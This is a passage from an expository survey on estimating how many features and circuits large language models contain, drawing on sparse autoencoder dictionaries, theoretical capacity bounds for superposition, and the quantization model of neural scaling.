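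These results are from 2024, and the model was already in use that March. Later dictionaries have not settled the matter, because the big releases have mostly added layers and models rather than more features per layer. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, spread across all its layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. On the download page for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google lists dictionaries with 16,000 to a million features and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models from Alibaba, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer.

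None of these dictionaries is large enough to test the frequency rule beyond the range in which it was found. If the rule also holds for Gemma 3, a dictionary with 256,000 alive features would have a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in 256,000 tokens, which is still fairly common.

Adding up the features in every layer probably counts many concepts more than once. The largest dense model in *Qwen-Scope* has 64 layers with 80,000 features each, or about 5 million in all, but many of these are probably repeats. When Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features in layer 1. Counting the features in only one layer would avoid this repetition but miss anything the model computes only in other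 layers.

Some dictionary entries may duplicate neurons. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". Templeton and colleagues had found little sign of this in Sonnet. For 82% of the features they checked in the 1M dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. The two findings are compatible, because a transcoder imitates one MLP, while the Sonnet features come from the residual stream, which collects the output of many. But a transcoder feature that matches a neuron adds nothing to a count that already includes the neurons.

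### Features that split and features with holes

A larger dictionary can have more features without covering more concepts. The 1M dictionary for Sonnet has a San Francisco feature, which corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the 34M dictionary. Researchers call this feature splitting. If it happened everywhere, the number of features would depend mainly on how finely the dictionary divides concepts.

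Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature in Haiku that makes the model say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, but no feature was active on all twelve. The features also became less general as the dictionaries got larger. The model may distinguish several contexts for "during", but these features are too narrow for someone who wants to know how it comes to say the word.

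A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. The general feature might then respond to "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". Absorption makes features harder to interpret, and it means that a "U.S. cities" feature may not cover the whole concept.

Splitting can't explain all the growth. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that had no counterpart in the corresponding part of the 1M dictionary. Splitting doesn't invalidate the frequency rule either, because the rule concerns whether a concept has at least one feature, and the judges accepted features for part of a concept. But it does mean that we can't infer a billion concepts from a billion features.

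One partial remedy is to group related features by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues did for their graphs. Another is Matryoshka training, which requires each nested portion of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own, so the first portion has to contain general features. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google team used a version of this training to reduce absorption. Either remedy would probably lower the feature count, but both require deciding how general a feature should be.

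### Families of concepts that form a curve

So far, the counting has assumed that every concept is either present or absent. Some concepts come in continuous families, such as years, temperatures or colours, and a model may represent a whole family as a curve or surface in its activity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how a family like this could use up a dictionary. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for such a curve or surface.)

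They treat training as a problem of dividing N dictionary entries among the things to be represented. If item i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ entries, training should minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …  with  n₁ + n₂ + … = N

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on item i, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. An ordinary concept needs one entry, and a second one doesn't help. The best solution is therefore one entry for each of the N most common concepts, which is the pattern that the frequency rule suggests.

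When data lie on a curve, adding dictionary entries can keep lowering an autoencoder's loss. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of entries grew, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of entries. Some other shapes could use many thousands.

Two exponents determine whether this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the frequency of the ith most common ordinary concept falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a family with n dictionary entries falls as n^−β. The benefit of covering one more ordinary concept then shrinks as i^−(1+α), while the benefit of giving the family one more entry shrinks as n^−(1+β). If β is smaller than α, the family's benefit shrinks more slowly, and the family eventually takes most of the new entries. In a simulation with one curved family and otherwise ordinary concepts, a dictionary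 of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

The same might happen without curves if a few things are much more common than the rest. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) describes a synthetic test with a very steep frequency distribution, in which the dictionary used nearly all its capacity on a handful of the most common clusters and represented the vast majority of the others poorly.

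The number of entries would then be a poor count of features, because a dictionary could have far more entries than the model has features and still miss most of the rare ones. Michaud and colleagues do not know α or β for a real model, and they leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries. When they used shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders didn't divide the shapes up, and extra entries soon stopped helping. The measured frequencies are also mildly reassuring. An exponent between −1.0 and −1.2 corresponds to an α of at most 0.2, so a family could take over only if β were below 0.2, which means extra entries would have to keep helping very slowly but almost indefinitely. But those frequencies describe the dictionaries' features, which curved families could themselves distort.

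In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved families in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours, among others. Moving the model's activity along a curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed its output smoothly, so the curves affect behaviour. They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on one layer. All five used more features for a family than its dimensions require, and many of the features overlapped. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which are active for every tenth year, and others for the decade.

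Counting each family once would lower the number. Bhalla and colleagues wrote a program that groups features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. It recovered the families for temperature and colour, and found one they hadn't known about, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider this grouping a workaround, because features that belong to several families blur the groups. They did not measure how much of a dictionary such families make up, which a count would require.

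### Dictionaries that disagree

If a dictionary listed the features a model really has, training it again should produce the same list. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested this by training 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries and was trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values. Two features from different runs counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

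On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, about 8% were still unstable. Combining the runs into one list would therefore make the feature count grow with the number of runs, even though the model stays the same.

The unstable features seem less important than the stable ones. They are active less often and mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But they are not just noise, because the unstable features from one run together occupy much the same region of the activity space as those from another, although each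 run divides that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the plane but rarely the 20 directions within it. Bhalla and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways.

So a count of features is fairly well defined for about half of this dictionary and partly arbitrary for the rest. The arbitrary share also depends on the type of autoencoder. Under 1% of features were unstable with the older type that Templeton and colleagues used, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features, although the reconstructions were somewhat worse. It is hard to say how large the arbitrary share would be in a dictionary with a billion features. Nearly all of them would be rare, and in GPT-2 the unstable features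 were the rarer ones.

Stability also helps check whether the features come from training. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed. An automatic system could still write plausible explanations for many of that model's features, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a feature belongs in the count.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

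The most damaging objection to the figure of a billion seems to be that a model may not need a separate feature for each concept it represents. Templeton and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. With 12 million features there are about 7 × 10¹³ possible pairs, so a model could in principle represent far more than a billion concepts without a billion features.

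The missing London boroughs could be an example. Sonnet evidently has information about all of them, but it might represent a lesser-known borough as a combination of "London borough", "south-east" and other properties. In that case, even a larger dictionary would not reveal a separate feature for that borough.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses particular pairs of adjacent words to show that a network can have information without having a feature for it. The best neurons distinguished the chosen pairs from other text almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1, but they did not respond specifically to those pairs. The transcoders did have features for the pairs.

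Larger dictionaries keep finding separate features for rarer concepts, but the training method could produce this result whether the model has those features or only combinations of others. Suppose the model represents New York City with two features at right angles, each with an activity of 1. The sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues used adds up the activities, so two separate entries give a penalty of 2. A single entry pointing along the diagonal reproduces the same vector with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. When a dictionary has spare entries, training therefore favors giving any common combination its own entry, even if the model has no separate feature for it.

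Changing the feature's activity and observing the model's behaviour might not settle this, because pushing along the diagonal also changes both original features. The frequency rule may therefore partly reflect how dictionaries use their spare capacity. If so, we can use it to estimate how large a dictionary must be to have an entry for a concept, but not how many features the model uses.

### From features to circuits

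Even an exact count of features would leave a large gap, because it leaves out the links between them. The 30 million features in the replacement model for Haiku can form

30,000,000 × 30,000,000 / 2 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁴

pairs. Features in the same layer cannot feed each other, which rules out some of these, but the number is still in the hundreds of trillions. How many circuits there are depends on how many of the possible links are real and on how one groups them.

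Many of the links calculated from the weights are only interference. Ameisen and colleagues' filter favours links between features that are active together, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result depends on the texts used to measure this. The filter also misses links that matter because they keep a feature switched off. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features that would make the model say it can't answer. If the suppression works, the two are never active together, and the filter gives the link a weight of zero. This calculation also leaves out all links that pass through attention heads.

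Attribution graphs give a rough idea of how many links matter on one prompt. According to Ameisen and colleagues, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, or roughly a hundred links per node. But the size of the graph depends heavily on the pruning. The graph for one prompt about an acronym had 236 nodes with light pruning, 55 with the default setting and 27 with heavy pruning. A feature may also have different important links on other prompts, so the average from one prompt can't be taken as the number of links per feature in the whole model.

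How to group features into circuits is equally unsettled. If each feature together with its inputs is one circuit, the replacement model has up to 30 million circuits. If circuits are larger and don't share links, the number of circuits is the total number of real links divided by the number of links per circuit. The following table shows this calculation for 30 million features. Both inputs are assumptions chosen to show the range.

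| Real incoming links per feature | 10 links per circuit | 100 links per circuit | 1,000 links per circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 million | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 100 | 300 million | 30 million | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 3 billion | 300 million | 30 million |

The table can reasonably be read as implying either millions or billions of circuits, and nothing in the dictionaries favours one over the other. Circuits surely share links, which would raise the numbers. Feature splitting also inflates the numbers, and by more than it inflates the number of features. If two linked features each split into eleven, one link can become as many as 121. If a model has a billion features instead of 30 million, every number in the table is about 33 times larger.

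## Upper limits from the size of the network

Unlike the dictionaries, the size of the network puts an upper limit on the count, because the network has a fixed number of parameters and each can hold only so much information. Several theorists have calculated upper limits on how many computations could fit into a network of a given size. Their results apply to computing with features, which takes far more room than storing them.

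### Storing a feature and computing one

A network can store many features in relatively few neurons as long as few of the features are active at a time. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons roughly squares the number of features that fit.

A network that only stores features does nothing with them. To answer the Dallas question, a model has to combine "Texas" and "capital" into something new. Theorists usually study the simplest combination, the AND of two features, which is active only when both of them are. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for active features and 0 for inactive ones, a single neuron can compute their AND:

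ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With one neuron per AND, though, a mere 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that the ANDs can share neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and subtract 1, so that it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are active. A single neuron's output doesn't identify which two, but averaging all the neurons connected to both features A and B shows whether both are active. If they are, all of these neurons respond. If A is active with another feature C instead, only the few also connected to C respond, and the average stays low. The method depends on sparsity, since with many active features nearly every neuron would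 respond whether or not A and B were both active.

The saving is large only for very large networks. The number of neurons in this construction grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that this power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, so sharing neurons reduces the number by a factor of 20 if the unknown constant multiplying the power is 1.

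Errors also build up when one layer computes on the output of another. Hänni and colleagues alternated layers of ANDs with layers that clean up the errors. According to their proof sketch, a network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 10,000, that is a million features per layer. They also guessed that a network can store and compute with about d² features, which would be 100 million at the same width.

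### Counting the functions a network must tell apart

Computing requires a much larger network than storing does, because the weights have to specify what to compute. Stored features can point in random directions, but a network that computes a million ANDs needs weights that determine which two features go into each AND and where the result comes out.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, turned this into a theorem. Take a list of m different ANDs and one network architecture that should be able to compute them in any order, depending on its parameters. There are m! possible orders. For each AND, choose a test input in which exactly its two features are active. Any two orders then produce different outputs on some test input, so they need different parameter settings. Ten ANDs have 3,628,800 orders, which takes at least 22 bits to tell apart.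 In general, the parameters must hold at least

log₂(m!) ≈ m log₂ m − 1.44m

bits. If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the network needs on the order of m log m parameters. And if it consists of a constant number of layers whose weight matrices are n by n, its parameter count grows as n², so it needs on the order of √(m log m) neurons. Turned around, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n² / log n features. Doubling the neurons therefore roughly quadruples the ceiling, whereas it squared the number of features a layer could store.

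Real networks make mistakes, and a network that is allowed some errors could treat two similar orders as one. To account for this, Adler and Shavit keep only orders that differ from each other on many test inputs. A network that errs on a limited share of those inputs still can't treat two of these orders as one. Phones use the same idea to reconstruct a message when some of the bits arrive wrong. The bound still holds, with a smaller constant.

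The proof assumes nothing about how the network works inside, so the bound is hard to avoid, but it does require the computations to be an arbitrary selection. The construction by Hänni and colleagues, which computes the AND of every pair of input features, uses fewer neurons than the bound would require for that many outputs, even when the input features share neurons. Shi and colleagues explain in their survey that this doesn't contradict the bound, because "compute every AND" is one fixed task and the parameters don't need to encode which task was chosen. The bound limits how many separately chosen computations a network can hold, and a regular family of computations may fit in a much smaller network.

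Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the upper limit. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons, sends both inputs there, and subtracts 1. It then averages over the set and cleans up the result before the next step. This takes on the order of √m log m neurons, only slightly more than the minimum. The design has a higher capacity than Hänni's deep circuits, which reach d^1.5, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to the thresholding after each stage. Shi and colleagues are more cautious in their survey because the two results also concern different tasks and input ranges.

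### The ceiling for a trillion parameters

For a model with a trillion parameters, dropping the constants gives m log₂ m = 10¹², so m ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰, or roughly 30 billion features. If all the parameters were in a single square matrix, the model would have a million neurons, and the formula n² / log₂ n would give 50 billion features. The two formulas are equivalent only up to a constant factor, so these results don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how rough the estimate is.

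Dropping the constants hides several assumptions. The base of the logarithm changes the result, since natural logarithms would give 41 billion. More importantly, setting the constant to 1 means assuming that each parameter holds one bit. The next table instead uses the full expressions from the proofs, under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Ceiling for a trillion parameters |
| --- | --- |
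| 1 bit per parameter, fixed order, no errors | 30 billion |
| 1 bit per parameter, fixed order, errors on up to a quarter of the test inputs | 60 billion |
| 16 bits per parameter, fixed order, no errors | 430 billion |
| 1 bit per parameter, any order, errors on just under an eighth | 5.5 trillion |

Weights are commonly stored in 16 bits, but developers often compress trained models to fewer bits with little loss, so the useful number of bits is probably lower. The last row covers the case where the network must compute the right set of ANDs but can output them in any order. This is arguably closer to what happens in the middle of a model, where later layers can adapt to the order that earlier layers use. The figure is so high because the proof for this case is much weaker, and the true limit may be far lower.

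Constants matter just as much when the task is fully specified. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated exactly how wide a randomly coded vector must be for the AND of every pair of features to be readable from it. For k active features out of m, with k much smaller than m, the required width is between 2k log m and 16k log m, depending on where each AND has its threshold and on whether the average number of errors must vanish or all the answers need only be right almost every time. This eightfold range in width, for one task and one kind of code, becomes a 64-fold range in capacity in a formula where capacity grows with the square of the width.

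The ceiling is therefore roughly tens of billions to a few trillion features. Adler and Shavit's construction falls short of that. It needs on the order of m log² m parameters for m features, so a trillion parameters would be enough for about 1.1 billion features, again ignoring constants. This assumes that at most two features are active at a time. For v active features, the number of neurons rises by a factor of about v · 2^v · log m, and v · 2^v alone is 10,240 for ten active features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had nearly 300 active features on an average token, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits, so the construction is useless for such inputs. The ceiling still applies, because its proof only needs inputs with two active features.

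The bound is more informative for small models. A billion separately chosen features in a fixed order need at least 28.5 billion bits, or 1.8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. By this accounting, Amodei's "billion or more concepts in even a small model" is possible if "small" means a few billion parameters, but not if it means a few hundred million. A model of that smaller size might still represent a billion concepts if many were regular combinations of others, because those would need fewer bits. The figure of "millions" of circuits is well within the bound if a circuit is one feature together with its inputs, since even the lowest ceiling in the table is thousands of times higher.

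### Packing whole circuits into one network

In 2024, interpretability researchers extended the argument from AND gates, which are very small circuits, to circuits of any kind by treating each one as a small neural network. Suppose T circuits, each d neurons wide, have to fit into one large network that is D neurons wide and has the same number of layers. If every circuit had its own neurons, D/d of them would fit. The researchers argued that many more fit if only a few are in use at a time, and that the limit depends on the total number of parameters in the circuits.

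The first version had a mistake in how errors pass from layer to layer. An inactive circuit's weights are still in the large network's matrices. Active circuits leak a little into the inactive ones that share neurons with them, and at the next layer the inactive circuits' weights process this leakage and pass it back as noise. If nothing stops it, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer. This factor is above 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the large network, which is the purpose of packing them. With ten times as many, the error would grow about a thousandfold in six layers. A single layer doesn't show the problem because the leakage returns only at the next layer.

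In 2025, a corrected version fixed this by spreading each circuit neuron over a small set of neurons in the large network, chosen so that no two circuit neurons share more than one. It also requires every circuit to ignore small inputs when it is inactive. Slight leakage then falls on the flat part of the ReLU and disappears, and noise can get through only at neurons that an active circuit is using. The squared error now grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of multiplying at each one. With logarithms and constants dropped, the number of circuits that fit is

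T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

where z is the number of circuits active at once. The main conclusion of the first version thus survived. D² is the number of weights in one layer of the large network and d² is the number in one layer of a circuit, so the circuits together can't have more parameters than the network does.

This formula counts circuits, so it is the most direct answer so far to how many a model can contain. A network 10,000 neurons wide could hold a million circuits of width 10 if only one were active at a time, or 10,000 if ten were active at once. If the circuits shared no neurons, it could hold 1,000. Nobody knows how many circuits are typically active at once in a language model (z), and the formula depends on the square of that number, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

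### The rotation test

To check the corrected mathematics, researchers set the weights of such a network by hand. Each circuit had to rotate an arrow in two dimensions by a fixed angle at each of five layers, with a different angle for each circuit. Each circuit also had an on-switch and was supposed to output nothing when the switch was off. Without the switch, it would have rotated the noise too. Each circuit therefore had four neurons, two for the arrow and two for the switch.

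The experiment packed 557 of these circuits into a network 1,000 neurons wide, which would have room for only 250 if the circuits shared no neurons. It then compared each arrow's position with the correct one. An error of 1 means the network did no better than always guessing the average position.

On average, the circuits beat this standard for the first three rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was active. All 557 circuits worked for two rotations with one active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The researchers compared the breakdown to a seizure, because once the noise is large enough to flip the switches of inactive circuits, those circuits produce more noise, which flips more switches.

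The predicted errors matched the measured ones while the errors were small. One of the researchers put the working range at values of T(d/D)² below 0.004. For this network, which has a width of 1,000, that means fewer than 250 circuits. Since 250 circuits would fit without any sharing, the theory works at this width only when sharing is unnecessary. The formula's leading term, (D/d)², would have allowed 62,500 circuits, but 557, under 1% of that figure, were already too many for a long computation.

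Wider networks should gain more from sharing. If the same 0.004 holds at a width of 10,000, about 25,000 such circuits would fit, ten times as many as without sharing, but nobody has tested this. The researchers thought that active error correction could keep the computation stable for more layers. The rotation circuits were a test of a general method, and a network designed only for rotations could probably hold more. Still, the experiment suggests that the asymptotic formulas greatly overestimate how many circuits fit in networks of a size people can build.

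### Whether trained networks use these designs

Hand-set weights show what a network can compute, but training might find a different solution or none. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network, usually with 1,000 neurons, to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. The network learned a dense solution, in which every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output, although the sparse design by Hänni and colleagues would also have worked.

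Each neuron gives each input one of two weights, for instance 0.1 or −0.25, with no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: both weights positive, both negative, and two mixed groups. Adding the typical activity of the first two groups and subtracting that of the mixed groups gives a number close to zero unless both inputs are active. Newgas argues that this dense design works better when few inputs are active because the readout averages over all the neurons, while the sparse design uses only those connected to both inputs. The network still used the dense design when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per AND.

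It is unclear how much this tells us about large models. In the sparse design, each neuron reads a share log² m / √d of the inputs, for m inputs and d neurons. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that share is about two thirds (using natural logarithms), so the design would hardly be sparse. With a million inputs, the formula gives a share above 1 until the layer has about 36,000 neurons. Newgas also gave the network a readout layer with many parameters, so the experiment tests how far neurons can be shared but doesn't approach the limit on parameters.

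Other toy networks do learn sparse codes, depending on the loss function used in training. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network of 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to 100 separate inputs. Under the usual squared error, it learned 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. An earlier network of this kind had seemed to do better, but later work traced its advantage to a side effect of its architecture. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. The loss was about 1/28 of what it would have been if the network had ignored half the inputs.

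To confirm that the set of neurons identifies the input, they took the activity that one input produces and placed it on another input's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second input every time. This is good evidence of computation in superposition, of a kind similar to Hänni's design. But the network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, and it has only one layer, so the noise that caused trouble in the rotation test never arises. Language models are not trained on either of these error measures, and it is unclear which of the two their training resembles more.

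Adler and Shavit's theorem is also difficult to apply here because it concerns an architecture that must be able to compute any of a huge family of functions. A trained language model computes only one function, which might have a much shorter description than its parameters suggest. Adler and Shavit sketch a possible way around this, in which the same architecture is trained on every reordering of a text. If each sufficiently different order led to a different model, the parameters would need enough bits to tell the orders apart. They did not try to prove this argument.

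The upper limit also doesn't measure how much of the available capacity a model uses. A model can even contain features it never uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that an observer can read the AND of every pair of inputs from a wide enough untrained layer with random weights. Counting everything that can be read from a model could therefore greatly overstate the number of computations it relies on.

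The researchers behind the rotation test suspect that real models stay far below the upper limits, and one of them based this partly on early attempts to split up the weights of GPT-2 small. They suggested that this is because the limits are for unrelated computations, whereas much of what a language model knows overlaps. For example, the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the capital of France is Paris, so a model can look up both facts with the same neurons, as part of one larger circuit for text that continues with "Paris". The number of circuits a model needs would then depend less on its size than on how much of its work can be shared this way.

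## Estimates from what the model does

A trained model may use much less capacity than its size allows, so some researchers base their estimates on its behaviour rather than its size. How fast a model's errors shrink as it grows may indicate how quickly it gains new skills. Ecologists also have formulas for estimating how many species a survey missed from the number it recorded only once or twice.

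### Skills in order of usefulness

Larger language models predict text better. Researchers measure prediction error by the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Average loss tends to follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by roughly the same percentage. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the power law arises because models learn discrete skills called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, so it is close to what other researchers call a circuit.

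Their theory has three assumptions. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first. And the frequencies follow a power law, similar to the Zipf's law that may hold for concepts but slightly steeper:

pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α)

Here pₖ is the share of tokens on which the kth most useful quantum helps, and α is a positive number. Suppose also that each token needs only one quantum, and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. A model with the first n quanta still does badly on tokens that need a later one, so its remaining excess loss is proportional to

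pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ≈ ∫ k^−(1+α) dk (from n to infinity) ∝ n^−α

If each quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. The slope of the loss curve therefore gives the slope of the frequency curve. In the six smaller of seven Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083. (The largest model did not fit the trend.)

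This shows how the number of quanta grows with model size but not how many there are, because nobody has measured C, the number of parameters per quantum. The slope is the same for any C, so a model with ten times as many parameters has ten times as many quanta. A model with a billion parameters has a million quanta if C is 1,000, and ten thousand if C is 100,000.

The height of the loss curve looks more promising, because it depends on n itself. Under the same assumptions, the share of the learnable loss that remains after n quanta is about n^−α. With an α of 0.083, a model that has eliminated half of the learnable loss would have about 4,200 quanta, and a model that has eliminated three quarters would have about 18 million. But it is hard to say how much of the loss on ordinary text is learnable, and small errors in α change the estimates a lot. With an α of 0.076, which Michaud and colleagues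 quote from earlier work, the estimate of 18 million rises to more than 80 million.

The theory does work on a problem designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd. They made some subtasks much more common than others, following a power law. The networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, and generally learned the more common ones earlier, but the average loss fell smoothly.

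Language models fit the theory less neatly. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which would mean that predicting most tokens takes several quanta. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they conceded that a smooth process might explain the loss curves more simply.

### Clustering predictions by their gradients

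To find actual quanta, Michaud and colleagues compared gradients. A prediction's gradient lists how much its loss would change if any one of the model's parameters changed slightly. If a model uses the same parameters for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. They computed this similarity for every pair of predictions, then used an algorithm to sort the predictions into clusters with similar gradients.

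The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embedding tables. They used 10,000 tokens to which the model had given a probability above 90%. They set the algorithm to produce 400 clusters, many of which were coherent. One contained continuations of numerical sequences, with various numbers as the correct answer. In most clusters the predicted token was always the same, though usually it was predicted for a consistent reason.

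The researchers chose the number of clusters, so 400 is not an estimate of the number of quanta. They were more interested in whether the cluster sizes follow the predicted power law. Combining results for many different numbers of clusters, they measured a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 they expected from the loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the expected slope, but also with many others. A very noisy simulation also produced similar-looking curves.

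Another problem is that the clusters come from tokens the model predicts with almost no loss. These tokens are the most common kind, but they barely affect the loss curve the theory is supposed to explain, because most of the average loss comes from tokens the model predicts badly.

### Thousands of circuits without a human

A year later, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automatically built circuits from such clusters in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used the same small model, usually called Pythia-70M, and again kept only tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. They also removed tokens that the model could predict by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, because these involve the well-known induction circuit.

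The researchers clustered 8,192 predictions by the model's internal activity, its gradients or both, and also ran a faster clustering method on 100,000 predictions. A program then searched for a circuit for each cluster, much as for a hand-picked task, but with sparse autoencoder features as the parts. This produced thousands of circuits, which they put on a public website.

That is far more than anyone has mapped by hand, but the number depends on the settings. In the smaller runs, the researchers chose the cluster count that produced the most clusters with more than one context. No setting could have revealed millions of circuits, because each prediction goes into one cluster and there were at most 100,000 predictions.

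Marks and colleagues found thousands of circuits automatically, but their best quality checks concern other circuits, found for four tasks they chose themselves, in which the model has to match a verb to its subject. On new sentences, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. They checked the automatic circuits mainly by looking at examples, and they called evaluating these circuits an important open problem.

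Two of the clusters that were examined closely contained more than one mechanism. In one, the correct next token is "to". The model predicts it in one way after words that an infinitive can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and in another way after an object, as in "They asked us to". In the other cluster, the model continues sequences, using both general features for "the next number" and narrow features for particular repeated patterns. Counting clusters would therefore miss some mechanisms. It could also count some twice, as happened with the hand-picked grammatical tasks, where the circuits for matching a verb to its subject across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase shared more than 85% of their features.

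### Later tests of the theory

Tokens that need several skills are a problem for any method that puts each token in one cluster. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) avoids this by calculating how much each direction of movement in the model's weights contributes to the change in a token's loss during training. It then clusters the tokens separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, clustering by the ordinary loss recovered only the position of each digit, while clustering by direction also recovered the skill of carrying.

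Another weakness of the 2023 theory is its assumption that skills are independent. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call this one of the theory's main limitations. They trained 40 networks on four small subtasks and a larger one that combines all four, and 27 of them learned the larger one. None of the 40 networks trained only on the larger subtask learned it. The order in which a model learns skills therefore depends on what it already knows as well as on how often each skill is useful, which makes it harder to infer those frequencies from the loss curve.

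Some of the theory's numerical predictions have held up better than others. If a quantum that is half as common takes twice as long to learn, the loss should fall with the number of training steps S as

S^−α/(1+α)

According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a related theory in which networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta people find often don't correspond to skills humans would recognise.

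Researchers still use the theory when they only need to describe growth. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) relies on it to explain why a more expressive architecture should improve faster with scale, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts it to training on a limited amount of text.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) made the most direct recent attempt to list a model's quanta, in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers to turn digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". At each stage of training, they calculated which predictions the latest update had helped. They then approximated this record with as few on-off units as possible, adding one unit at a time and stopping when the next would explain less than 3% of the variation in its layer. This gave 13 candidate quanta, and a finer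 analysis gave 22. A model rebuilt from the 13 made the same top prediction as the original 84.7% of the time.

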